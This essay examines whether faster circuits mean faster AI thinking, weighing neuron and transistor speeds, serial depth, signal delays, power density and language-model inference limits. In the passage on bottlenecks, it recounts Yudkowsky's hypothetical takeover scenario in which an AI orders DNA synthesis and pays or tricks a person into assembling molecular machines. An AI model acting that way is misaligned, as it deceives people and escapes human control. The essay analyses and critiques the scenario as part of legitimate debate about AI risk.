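# Do faster circuits mean faster intellectual work? The argument from the speed of brains and electronics

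## The claim that a machine could do millennia of thinking in days

The argument from speed starts from the fact that the switches on a computer chip work millions of times faster than the nerve cells in a brain. Several writers have concluded that an artificial intelligence (AI) with no more than ordinary human ability would think about a million times faster than people do, and would get through thousands of years of intellectual work in a week. The argument comes up in debates about the risks of AI because, if it holds, speed alone would put machines far ahead of people who are just as clever.

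### Neurons, chips and two kinds of fast

A neuron is a cell that passes chemical and electrical signals to other cells. As Phillips explains in *Speed of the Human Brain*, it receives signals through thin projections called dendrites and sends them along a longer one, the axon. A small gap called the synapse separates the neuron from the next cell. When a neuron fires, a brief electrical pulse, or spike, runs down the axon.

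The argument draws on both how often a neuron can fire and how fast the pulse travels. The philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the peak firing rate at about 200 times a second in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that appears in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Rennie (2010), in *The Speed of Neurons*, gives a pulse speed of 10 to 120 metres per second in axons with a sheath of myelin, an insulator that makes the pulse jump from one gap in the sheath to the next. In axons without the sheath, the pulse often travels at only 5 to 25 metres per second.

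A modern processor holds billions of transistors, which are tiny electronic switches. A regular electrical pulse, called the clock, keeps them in step, and at each tick the circuits carry out one small piece of work. A clock rate of 2 gigahertz (GHz) means two billion ticks a second.

A fast clock shortens each step but does not by itself determine how much work gets done in total. Latency is the time one operation takes from start to finish, and throughput is the total work finished per second. If a loaf takes an hour to bake, ten ovens can bake ten loaves an hour, but each loaf still takes an hour. The ovens work in parallel. Mixing, proving and baking a single loaf is serial work, because each stage needs the result of the one before. A task's serial depth is the number of steps that must follow one another in this way, and extra ovens do not reduce it.

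Brains are slow and extremely parallel. Bostrom estimates that anything a brain does in under a second can use not much more than a hundred sequential steps, and perhaps only a few dozen. According to The Conversation, a sprinter can hear the gun and start running in less than 150 milliseconds, and even the simplest thoughts involve hundreds of thousands of neurons. At 200 firings a second, 150 milliseconds is enough time for 30 firings in a row. Parallelism compensates for this so well that, in Bostrom's 2014 judgment, the brain's total computing power still compared well with that of digital computers, even though their processors ran at ten million times the frequency of neurons. The best supercomputers had by then come within the range of plausible estimates for the brain's computing power.

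### Who made the claim, and how firmly

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, set out the argument in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He noted that the fastest neurons on record fire 1,000 times a second, and that the fastest axons conduct signals at 150 metres a second, a two-millionth of the speed of light. Each operation at a synapse dissipates about 15,000 attojoules (an attojoule is a billionth of a billionth of a joule), while the thermodynamic minimum at room temperature is 0.003 attojoules per bit. This gap matters because a brain that did a million times as many operations per second, using the same energy for each, would give off a million times the heat. Yudkowsky concluded that it is physically possible to build a brain that computes a million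 times as fast as a human brain without making it smaller or colder. A human mind running at that rate would live through a year in 31 seconds of outside time, and a millennium in eight and a half hours.

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had already described such minds in 1993 and, as Yudkowsky notes, called them "weak superintelligence". Vinge was unimpressed by speed alone, and asked whether a thousand years of life as a very fast dog would add up to any human insight.

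Bostrom (2009) gave a short version of the argument in an essay called *Superintelligence*, writing that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one, and that better architectures and learning algorithms might matter even more. His 2014 book of the same title called the idea speed superintelligence, meaning an intellect that does what a human intellect does, only faster. The book's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a hypothetical computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think as that brain does. In the passage that Milan quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed would need only seconds to get through a book and a single afternoon to produce a doctoral thesis. At a million times human speed, it would fit a thousand years of intellectual work into one working day.

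Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and philosopher, brought the argument to a much larger audience at the TEDSummit conference in June 2016. His talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, has more than six million views on TED's website. Harris asked listeners to imagine a machine no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. He said that electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so the machine should think about a million times faster than its makers. In every week of running, he said, it "will perform 20,000 years" of human-level work. He added that a company or country six months ahead of its rivals would be 500,000 years ahead, "at a minimum".

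The most recent of these statements is from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that the laws of physics permit minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than humans, "if not millions or billions". For existing hardware, they give a lower figure of 10,000 times, after allowing a thousand transistor operations for every spike.

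These authors make claims of different strengths. Yudkowsky's 2008 claim is about what someone could physically build, and he introduces the sped-up mind with an "if". Elsewhere in the chapter he doubts that a thousand times the hardware would give anything like a thousand times the effective intelligence, though he puts little weight on that doubt without a calculation behind it. Bostrom's claim is also conditional, describing what an emulation could do if it ran a million times faster. Yudkowsky and Soares fall between a conditional claim and a forecast. They say that their comparison doesn't predict how many operations a full simulation of a neuron would take, but they hold that digital minds on the chips of 2025 could be "overwhelmingly faster" than biological ones. Only Harris makes a forecast. His machine is imaginary, but he says that once it exists it *should* think a million times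 faster and *will* do the 20,000 years of work, with no further condition. He also leaves out the physics, so a listener cannot tell how much of the factor of a million is a limit and how much is an expectation.

### Checking the sums

The multiplication is sound. A year of 365.25 days has 31,557,600 seconds, so at a million-fold speedup it passes in 31.6 seconds and a millennium in just under 8.8 hours. A week becomes about 19,200 years. Yudkowsky gives 19,500, apparently because he divided the week's 604,800 seconds by a rounded 31, and Harris rounds up to 20,000. Half a year becomes exactly 500,000 years. Bostrom's example of a thesis written in an afternoon also works, since four hours at 10,000 times human speed is 40,000 hours, or about four and a half years without a break. Only his dropped teacup looks generous. He has the 10,000-fold mind watch it fall for "several hours", but a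 cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which stretches to an hour and a quarter.

What the week contains depends almost entirely on which factor goes in.

| Thinking speedup | A year passes in | A millennium passes in | One week holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 37 days | 190 years |
| 1 million | 31.6 seconds | 8.8 hours | 19,200 years |
| 2.5 million | 12.6 seconds | 3.5 hours | 48,000 years |
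| 10 million | 3.2 seconds | 53 minutes | 192,000 years |

The largest of these factors, ten million, is the speed of Bostrom's 2 GHz processor divided by the 200 Hz of his neuron. The 2.5 million is the speed of light, 300 million metres per second, divided by his 120 metres per second for a nerve fibre. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, rounds this to "about two million". Harris does not derive his million, but it is at the low end of the usual range.

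The ratio depends on the firing rate chosen. With Yudkowsky's fastest neurons, at 1,000 firings a second, the same 2 GHz chip is only two million times faster. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* estimates that the average neuron fires between 0.1 and 2 times a second, which would put the ratio in the billions. But the peak rate is the fairer comparison with a clock speed, because an average mostly reflects how busy neurons are rather than how quickly one can respond.

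Signal speed is a separate constraint, because a step is of little use until its result reaches the part of the system that needs it. A pulse at 120 metres per second crosses 15 centimetres, roughly the length of a brain, in 1.25 milliseconds, well within the 5 milliseconds between firings at the peak rate. Light covers the same distance in half a nanosecond, which is one whole tick of a 2 GHz clock. The electronic signal is far faster in absolute terms, but its delay is longer relative to the time between steps. Bostrom uses the signal speeds to argue that if any two parts of a system must be able to exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds, a biological brain can be no larger than about 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic one could be as big as a dwarf planet.

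### Three conversions

Getting from a clock rate to a discovery takes three conversions, each of which needs its own assumption. Harris makes all three in a few sentences.

The switching ratio is the rate of the chip's clock divided by the rate at which a neuron fires. The thinking speedup is how many times faster the machine completes the same train of thought. Serial depth connects them, because the time a thought takes is the number of steps that must follow one another, divided by the number of steps per second. That gives

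thinking speedup = switching ratio × (serial steps in the brain ÷ serial steps in the machine).

A thought that needs 100 neural firings in a row takes half a second at 200 firings per second. If a machine also needs 100 steps, at one per tick of a 2 GHz clock, it finishes in 50 nanoseconds, which is ten million times faster. If it needs 100,000 steps, it takes 50 microseconds and is only 10,000 times faster. Harris's inference assumes that the brain and the machine need the same number of sequential steps, but nothing in the physics of transistors makes those numbers equal. The formula also assumes that the hardware can do at each step everything the brain does in parallel, and a fast clock alone does not provide that throughput.

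The usual way to convert a thinking speedup into human-years of work is to multiply it by the time the machine runs. This calculation doesn't distinguish one fast mind from many ordinary ones. One mind thinking a million times faster than normal for a week yields 19,200 years of thought, and a million minds thinking at normal speed for the same week yield the same total. But the fast mind can follow a single chain of reasoning for millennia, while each of the million minds has only a week. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. The guide also mentions that a group brings a variety of knowledge and approaches that a single fast thinker may lack.

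Harris's unit is also ambiguous. His machine matches a team, so the 20,000 years could be years of one researcher's work or years of the whole team's, and for a team of ten the two readings differ tenfold. It also matters whether a year means a calendar year or a working year. Vinge's dog is relevant too, because speed multiplies whatever ability the mind already has. Harris's machine does useful work only because he stipulates that it is as good as researchers at a leading university.

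The last step in the argument is from work to results, and Harris's remark about the six-month lead depends on it. Being 500,000 years "ahead" of a rival means having the inventions those years would produce, and faster thinking can deliver them only if a lack of thinking was what held them back. *Superintelligence 6* summarizes Kevin Kelly's view that faster thought cannot speed up progress all that much, because slower processes will soon become the bottleneck.

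Yudkowsky anticipated this objection in 2008. He called it a failure of imagination to suppose that a fast mind must work at the pace of the people who carry out its instructions. Molecules interact in femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), and the engineer K. Eric Drexler had analysed molecular manipulators that would complete more than a million operations per second. A mind with so much time to think about each move would look for the fastest way to get such tools, and Yudkowsky sketched one. In his scenario, the AI learns to design proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that synthesise them to order, and finds someone who can be paid or tricked into mixing the vials that come back. The proteins form a crude molecular machine, which builds better ones. He guessed that this might take about a week, and that afterwards events would move on the AI's timescale.

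He was open about this being only a scenario he had thought up, but its timetable is informative because almost none of the week is spent thinking. Some laboratories advertised a turnaround of 72 hours, which would feel like about 8,200 years to a mind running a million times faster than ours. Until the molecular tools exist, progress is limited by laboratory work and delivery, which faster thinking does not speed up. Yudkowsky and Soares still answer the objection in a similar way. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they suggest that a fast mind could run many tests at once and interpret the messy data by reasoning, or ask a laboratory for one bacterium that makes every drug it wants to try.

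Some forecasts estimate the pace of research directly instead of deriving it from circuit speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. That would speed up output by a factor of roughly ten to a few hundred, thousands of times smaller than the millionfold speedup in Harris's talk.

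## From the speed of a switch to the speed of a thought

Serial depth is not the only thing that separates a switching ratio from a thinking speedup. The result of each step also has to travel to wherever the next one takes place, and the formula in the previous section left out that time. A fuller version is

thinking speedup = (serial steps in the brain × time per brain step) ÷ (serial steps in the machine × time per machine step),

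where the time per machine step includes both the switching and the movement of signals.

Suppose that a brain recognises a face in 100 steps of 5 milliseconds each, or half a second. A machine that needs 100,000 steps of one nanosecond each finishes in a tenth of a millisecond, which is 5,000 times faster. If each step also spends nine nanoseconds waiting for data, the machine takes one millisecond and is only 500 times faster, at the same clock rate. So the argument from speed depends not only on the clock rate but also on how many machine steps replace one brain step and how long the data takes to arrive.

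### Von Neumann's comparison

In *The Computer & the Brain*, John von Neumann (1958), the mathematician who set out the basic design that most computers still follow, compared neurons with machine parts. He wrote that a neuron needs about 15 milliseconds to fire and recover, while vacuum tubes and the then-new transistors reacted in a microsecond or less, making them 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. But a neuron took up 100 million to a billion times less space than a transistor and gave off less heat by about the same factor. Dividing one advantage by the other, he estimated that neurons could perform about 10,000 times as many operations per second as machine parts of the same total volume or power.

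Von Neumann immediately qualified this figure, because the division treats speed and numbers as interchangeable. Some operations must wait for the results of others, so extra parts cannot always make up for slow ones. A fast serial machine can do a parallel machine's work one piece at a time, but it needs more memory to store the intermediate results. He expected brains to be highly parallel, machines to be more serial, and the two to be organised very differently.

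Transistors now switch 100 to 1,000 times faster than von Neumann's did, and the brain's lead in energy efficiency has shrunk even more. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, the researcher Ege Erdil (2024) uses an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) per second on 20 watts. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor built for AI work, does about the same on 700 watts. By that estimate, the brain is only 35 times more efficient. The comparison with von Neumann's figure of 10,000 is rough, since he counted firings and switchings, not arithmetic.

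The speed of a neuron depends on what one measures. Von Neumann also gave a much shorter time, a few ten-thousandths of a second, for a pulse to cross a synapse and set off the next neuron. He preferred the 15 milliseconds because a neuron cannot respond normally again until it has recovered. The shorter time is a reasonable choice for serial depth, though, because a signal can pass down a chain of different neurons without any of them firing twice. If a brain step took half a millisecond, the switching ratio would be 30 times smaller than his preferred figure implies. But neurons usually also need time to gather pulses from many others, which is one reason to use a few milliseconds per step.

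### A hundred steps

Jerome Feldman, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, used the slowness of neurons to work out what kind of computation a brain can be doing. He pointed out in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (Feldman, 1986) that in many kinds of task people react within a few tenths of a second, which is only about a hundred times as long as a neuron takes to switch. Feldman called this the 100-step rule, and Bostrom later gave much the same limit. The rule implies that the brain does not work like a conventional computer, in which a processor fetches one instruction after another from a passive memory, because such a brain would be too slow by many orders of magnitude.

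His examples a year later were naming a picture and deciding whether a sound is an English noun, which people can do in about half a second. *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (Feldman, Fanty and colleagues, 1987) reports that the best AI programs for these tasks were much less general and needed millions of steps.

To get so much done in 100 steps, the brain has to do a great deal in each one. Feldman estimated that the brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with some 10,000 connections. At 100 spikes a second, a single neuron passes on only about five bits, enough for one letter of the alphabet. He concluded that much of the brain's computing power comes from the connections.

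Von Neumann had also concluded that the brain works in few successive steps, but he argued from its lack of precision. Nerves signal quantities by how often they fire, usually 50 to 200 times a second, which conveys a number to only two or three decimal places. Errors grow in a long calculation, so he expected a computer with tasks as complicated as the brain's to need ten or twelve places. A system as imprecise as the brain cannot rely on long chains of arithmetic. Von Neumann noted that the retina considerably reorganises an image using only three synapses in a row. An early text on the perceptron, a forerunner of today's neural networks, repeated his point and contrasted the brain with programs that may need millions of successive steps. The blog post *Brain Wars* reproduces the passage.

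Feldman's rule applies to quick, simple acts. A mathematician who works on a proof for an hour at 200 steps a second has time for 720,000 steps in a row, so sustained thought can involve a long chain of steps even though each act of recognition takes only a few.

A machine that copied the brain's method could therefore be extremely fast, since 100 one-nanosecond steps take a ten-millionth of a second. But it would also have to match the brain's parallelism. Feldman and colleagues accepted that electronics switched a million times faster than neurons but considered connections the more serious problem. A neuron can connect to thousands of others, while an element on a conventional chip in 1987 rarely fed even six.

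A machine less parallel than the brain has to do some of the parallel work in sequence, but it may still finish sooner. A million steps of one nanosecond take a millisecond, 1/500 of the time the person takes to name the picture. A commenter on Erdil's post argued more generally that faster basic operations let a machine reach the same result in the same time with a worse algorithm.

### A thousand operations per spike

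The most careful version of the speed argument allows for this kind of waste. Yudkowsky and Soares start with a transistor that switches a billion times a second and a fast neuron that spikes 100 times a second. They then assume that the work of one spike takes 1,000 transistor operations in a row:

10^9 switchings per second ÷ 100 spikes per second ÷ 1,000 operations per spike = 10,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from a cruder model to reach the figure of a thousand. In this model, every neuron is either firing or silent at any moment. A device built on it would store the pattern of firing in transistors and use fixed circuits to work out the next pattern from the current one. It would run at the speed of its transistors, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it could do a brain's work, because real spikes rise and fall at different rates and a device with fixed rules could not learn.

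They then make the spike more complicated, using hundreds of transistors to represent its strength and requiring them to change state 1,000 times in sequence for every spike. They picture a pulse that goes through 999 interactions along the nerve, each changing the pulse's strength in a way that affects the next. They consider this a very generous allowance. Even so, the transistors complete the whole sequence 10,000 times in the hundredth of a second between spikes.

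The thousand refers to consecutive steps, and any number of transistors may switch during each one. For example, a single adder needs 999 additions, one after another, to sum 1,000 numbers. With 500 adders, the machine can add the numbers in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. It still does 999 additions, but finishes about 100 times faster. Matrix multiplication, the main operation in today's neural networks, can also be done in parallel. Another commenter on Erdil's post noted that the number of serial steps needed to multiply two matrices grows only with the logarithm of their size.

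Yudkowsky and Soares concede that their estimate of 1,000 switchings covers only the information a spike carries, not the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. As far as they know, scientists do not agree on how many transistors that computation would take. They would be surprised if it needed well over 1,000 switchings in series, because biological computation tends to be parallel. If it needed another 1,000, the total would be 2,000 and the speedup would fall to 5,000.

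### The dispute over the thousand

The argument takes up only two sentences in their 2025 book, without these explanations. Online that year, one critic called it an egregious error and another called it utterly false. The main objection was that a spike involves far more than 1,000 transistor operations. Even on a low estimate, each firing involves one arithmetic operation at each of a neuron's 1,000 synapses. A general-purpose 16-bit multiplier has about 5,000 logic gates of four transistors each, so the neuron would need about 20 million transistors for its multipliers alone. One critic would not rule out billions of operations per spike.

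Defenders replied that working in parallel takes more hardware but no more time. Twenty million transistors working side by side finish their multiplications in the time one multiplication takes. The defenders read "1,000 transistor operations" as 1,000 clock cycles, with as many transistors as necessary switching in each.

The allowance looks ample for a simple model neuron that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. With 10,000 connections, that takes one round of multiplication and 14 rounds of addition. At eight clock cycles a round, which one defender gave as a typical time for a multiplication, the neuron finishes in 120 cycles. Real neurons may do much more. Von Neumann already suspected that a neuron's response could depend on where on its surface the pulses arrive, and on complicated relations between those places. Nobody in the dispute gave a measurement of how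 many steps a real neuron must do in sequence. But the machine would slow to human speed only if each spike took ten million cycles in a row.

Another objection was based on the time an H100 GPU would need to simulate one round of firing among 7,000 neurons, each connected to all the others. The critic treated this as a 7,000 by 7,000 matrix multiplication and estimated that it would take 700 billion operations, or about a millisecond on an H100, which is a million clock cycles. But that is the number of operations needed to multiply two such matrices. Updating the neurons once means multiplying one matrix by a single list of 7,000 numbers, which takes about 100 million operations, 7,000 times fewer.

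The critic who had called the claim utterly false first narrowed the objection, saying that AIs might well run faster than people but that the transistor argument did not show it. After reading the replies, the critic withdrew that objection too and called the argument directionally correct. Someone else objected to the withdrawal, then accepted the reading in terms of serial steps but pointed out how much hardware it would require. A GPU has roughly as many transistors as a brain has neurons, and uses roughly the resources of one person. If each neuron needs millions of transistors, one fast mind needs a large cluster of GPUs.

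The defenders were right about delay, but the book's passage does not indicate how much machinery it assumes, as the critics correctly objected.

Erdil had raised a different objection a year earlier. He argued that the clock tick is the wrong unit for the speed of thought because a GPU does nothing useful in a single tick, since fetching data and starting a calculation take far longer. One reply was that a neuron firing once is not a useful piece of thinking either. That is a fair answer to an objection in principle to the comparison, but the delays Erdil listed are real, and they are large on existing chips.

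### How far a signal has to travel

Parallel hardware takes up space, and signals need time to cross it. *Brain performance in TEPS*, by the research group AI Impacts, compares brains and computers by how quickly they move information around a network. It describes how, as a computer grows, the number of connections needed for quick communication rises faster than the number of processors. Brains also use a substantial part of their energy for communication, sending pulses along axons.

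In a comment on Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed an extreme design in which every connection in a language model has its own multiplier, just as every connection in the brain has its own physical machinery. An H100 has the equivalent of about 564,000 multipliers, so a model with 175 billion connections would need 310,384 times as much silicon as an H100. The engineer estimated that the model would then run one to two million times faster than a brain. He assumed that the brain's circuits work at one or two kilohertz.

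Erdil answered by considering a chip on the scale of a brain. With 10^15 multipliers, it would need about two billion times the area of an H100, or roughly 2 square kilometres. Light takes 3.3 microseconds to travel one kilometre, so a single clock could not synchronize the whole chip at more than about 300 kilohertz. That is only 300 times faster than a circuit running at one kilohertz. He added that one tick could not complete a thought, because the later layers of a network need the results of the earlier ones. He conceded that such a slow chip might give off little enough heat for its builders to stack it in three dimensions, which would shorten the distances.

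The engineer replied that nobody would build it as one chip with one clock. The multipliers would sit on about 10,000 separate chips joined by optical links, with a cluster of chips for each layer of the network. Each chip would keep its own fast clock, and only the results would travel between chips. Erdil asked whether the delay would still be about the same, since the next layer has to wait for the signal.

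How much it matters depends on how often a signal has to cross the whole machine. The thousand operations in Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate belong to a single spike, so they can happen close together, and only the finished spike has to travel. The table adds one journey per spike to their figures. The shorter journey comes from the engineer's example of a person who responds to an event in 300 milliseconds. The engineer allowed 187 milliseconds of that for the brain, enough for 187 layers at one kilohertz. Dividing Erdil's 2 square kilometres equally among those layers gives clusters about 100 metres across.

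| Machine steps per spike, at 1 nanosecond each | Signal's journey per spike | Total time per spike | Thinking speedup over a brain at 100 spikes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 nanosecond | 10 million |
| 1,000 | none | 1 microsecond | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 metres, 0.33 microseconds | 1.33 microseconds | 7,500 |
| 1,000 | 1 kilometre, 3.3 microseconds | 4.3 microseconds | 2,300 |
| 1 million | none | 1 millisecond | 10 |

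The speed of light is therefore a limited problem for the ten-thousand-fold estimate, but a much bigger one for the millions that Yudkowsky and Soares also mention as physically possible. At a million times human speed, the machine has ten nanoseconds for each spike, and light travels only three metres in that time. Two square kilometres of chips, each a millimetre thick and stacked with no gaps, would make a cube nearly 13 metres on a side. The machine would need much denser components, or a design in which most signals travel only short distances, and it would still have to get rid of its heat.

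### Power density

Heat is also an argument for fast machines. One defender of the clock-speed comparison, replying to Erdil, calculated that a desktop processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre. If the chip is a millimetre thick, that is 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre. A brain gives off about 10 watts from 1,000 cubic centimetres, or 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre. The processor therefore gives off 100,000 times as much heat per unit of volume, though the same commenter put the ratio at roughly 10,000 in the 2025 dispute.

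The inference is that evolution left the brain running far below what matter can withstand, while chips are already close to their limits. Once someone can run the brain's computation in silicon, they could run it at a much higher power density, and chip designers usually use extra power to make the clock faster. This argument reaches a conclusion close to Yudkowsky and Soares's without counting operations per spike.

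But this calculation uses only the volume of the silicon, and a chip at that density needs a much larger apparatus to carry the heat away. If a 700-watt GPU takes up ten litres, including its share of the cooling, power supply and cabling, its density is 0.07 watts per cubic centimetre, only seven times the brain's. Some of the extra power is also lost to inefficiency, since the H100 needs 35 times the brain's power for the same estimated amount of arithmetic. Power density shows there is room for faster hardware, but it is weak evidence for any particular speedup.

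### Slowness as good engineering

The engineer Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain's low speed is probably an efficient use of limited energy. Moving information takes energy in proportion to the distance, so an efficient design keeps its computing next to its memory. The brain spreads about 20 watts over an enormous memory and uses all of it, slowly. A fast processor with the same power could use only a small memory. On this view, the brain gives up a factor of a million in speed to get as much intelligence as possible out of each cycle and each joule.

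Cannell also disputes the physics behind the million-fold claims. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he argues that the thermodynamic minimum Yudkowsky compares with the brain's energy use applies to a simple binary switch, whereas a synapse does something closer to a multiplication, which takes orders of magnitude more energy. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), he calculates that if a brain performs 10^14 synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, making it a million times more efficient would leave about one electronvolt per operation, less than a conventional circuit needs to work reliably. Reversible computers, which avoid the energy loss from erasing information, might manage it in theory, but probably only with enormous sacrifices in size, materials or reliability.

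Yudkowsky and Cannell also disagree about the value of serial computing. In a passage that Cannell quotes, Yudkowsky argues that a designer who can run a billion operations a second in sequence, instead of 100, can build general intelligence with fewer operations in total. A serial machine can do parallel work one step at a time, but a parallel machine cannot always do serial work all at once, an asymmetry von Neumann described. Cannell answers that running one instruction at a time on a chip with 100 billion transistors leaves nearly all of them idle. In the same cycle, the chip could do tens or even hundreds of thousands of low-precision arithmetic operations. He notes that the systems that have brought AI closest to human ability simulate shallow, highly parallel networks.

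Cannell concludes that a superintelligence, however cleverly designed, could not think much faster than an artificial brain on equivalent hardware at the same clock rate, because the brain's method already needs so few steps. The artificial brain may itself be far faster than a biological one, so his conclusion does not mean that machines must think at human speed.

Cannell's critics focused on the words "equivalent hardware". In the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, one reader objected that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Another recalled an earlier exchange about birds and jets. A bird may use fewer calories per mile, but a jet has a higher top speed and carries more passengers. According to this reader, Cannell had agreed that energy would not be a tight constraint on early human-level AI, although he expected it to become a growing share of the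 cost. If so, his efficiency argument is about what fast machines would cost, not whether they are possible.

### The price of one fast mind

The physics of signals and heat allows a machine to think thousands of times faster than a person, if someone finds a method that takes no more than about a thousand serial steps for each step in the brain. The arithmetic alone would not require an impractical amount of power. If one H100 matches a brain, as Erdil's figures suggest, a mind 10,000 times faster needs the arithmetic of 10,000 H100s, which draw 7 megawatts. A mind a million times faster needs a million H100s and 700 megawatts, about the output of a large power station.

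Memory limits increase the hardware needed for such a speedup. Cannell estimates that a high-end GPU can perform 10^15 operations a second but only about 10^12 memory accesses, and that the brain's capacity is about 10 terabytes, or 100 times what such a GPU holds. A hundred GPUs could therefore store a brain-sized network, but together they could read from memory only about 10^14 times a second, which barely matches his estimate for the brain's synapses. The mind would run at roughly human speed, even though the hardware could do many times as much arithmetic as the brain. At the same rate per GPU, a 10,000-fold speedup would take a million GPUs instead of 10,000, and communication between them would add further delays.

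Giving every connection its own multiplier avoids the memory problem, but at Erdil's scale it takes as much silicon as nearly two billion H100s. Another commenter put projected shipments for 2024 at two million, and at that rate, shipping that many would take almost 900 years. Most of the machine would also be idle whenever it ran a single chain of thought, because each layer needs the output of the one before. The engineer who proposed the design did not expect anyone to build it. He wrote that slower systems that share their hardware among many tasks get far more economic value out of the same silicon and power.

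## How fast language models run on real chips

Language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, write one token at a time, a token being a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word on average. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so the speed of a single answer shows how much serial speed engineers get from working chips. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra writes about 54 tokens a second at standard speed, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A special service for another leading OpenAI model reaches 750 tokens a second, and a small model built into the circuits of a chip reaches 17,000.

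### One token, step by step

The software splits the text into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often about a hundred. In each layer, the attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feedforward part then transforms each token's list separately. Nearly all the work in both parts is matrix multiplication, which combines the lists with large tables of weights, the numbers the model learned in training.

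Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, counts four matrix multiplications per layer that must run one after another. One prepares the inputs to attention, one processes its output, and two make up the feedforward part. Running attention and the feedforward part in parallel, as Google's PaLM models do, can cut the four steps to two.

After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and sends it through all the layers to get the next one. The tokens of the user's question are available from the start, so the chip can process them in parallel. It has to generate the answer one token at a time, because each token must be chosen before the model can compute the next.

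### Fifty tokens a second

Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (January 2024) gives times for these steps on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. The A100's clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second, but fetching a number from the nearest memory on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest, 200 to 350. With the other delays in starting a calculation, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. One that makes good use of the chip's arithmetic circuits takes at least about 100 microseconds.

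Erdil assumed a model with 100 layers and two multiplications in a row per layer:

200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second.

Efficient use of the chip requires the 100 microseconds, but shorter times are possible. At 4.5 microseconds each, the 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens a second, but most of the chip's arithmetic circuits would sit idle. The calculation based on 100 microseconds therefore shows how fast a provider could run a model without wasting expensive hardware.

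GPT-6 Astra's 54 tokens a second is very close to Erdil's figure, though models and chips have changed since then. Standard speeds have stayed low partly because providers can use better chips to run larger models or serve more customers instead of speeding up each answer.

### Reading the weights

Memory speed is another limit. A GPU keeps a model's weights in separate memory chips next to the processor and must reread them for every token. The H100 reads about 3.3 terabytes a second. A model with 70 billion weights of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes, so reading it once takes 21 milliseconds, which alone limits a single GPU to 47 tokens a second.

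The arithmetic takes far less time, 0.07 milliseconds. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token, or 140 billion operations in all, and the H100 can do 2 quadrillion a second at this precision. A GPU generating one answer at a time therefore spends more than 99% of its time moving data.

Long conversations increase the amount of data the chip has to read. The software stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them, and the chip reads these results each time the model generates a token. For Mistral Large 2, an open model with 123 billion weights, Erdil calculates that a text of 100,000 tokens adds 36 gigabytes to the 244 gigabytes of weights.

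Several GPUs can share the reading if each takes part of the weights. But then each GPU has only part of the result of every multiplication, and they have to combine the parts before the next step. Erdil's simplest model of the delay is

time per token = layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√N − 1) + size of the weights ÷ (N × memory speed),

where N is the number of GPUs. The first term is the time for exchanging results. It grows with the square root of N because an efficient arrangement divides each table of weights along both its length and its width. The table applies the formula to Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers and about 141 gigabytes of weights at two bytes each.

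| H100 GPUs | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.4 ms | 0.3 ms | 46 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 153 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 234 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |
| 400 | 0.1 ms | 12.2 ms | 82 |

For this model, 26 GPUs give the fastest answer, and adding more slows it down. A different network between the GPUs would reduce the delay in the largest clusters, but in Erdil's more detailed model, too, the main limit on the speed of short answers is communication rather than arithmetic.

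As a rule of thumb, a language model's speed is inversely proportional to the square root of its number of weights, so a model four times as large writes half as fast. Erdil cites measurements of the PaLM models on Google's own chips that fit this rule well. The models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token.

### Memory beside the processor

The largest gains in speed have come from keeping the weights on the same piece of silicon as the circuits that use them. Memory of this kind takes up much more space per bit than the memory beside a GPU. The chip maker Cerebras makes room for it by building one processor from a whole wafer, the silicon disc that other manufacturers cut into many chips. Each wafer has 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of memory, which the cores together read at 21 petabytes a second (Cerebras, 2026), over 6,000 times the H100's rate.

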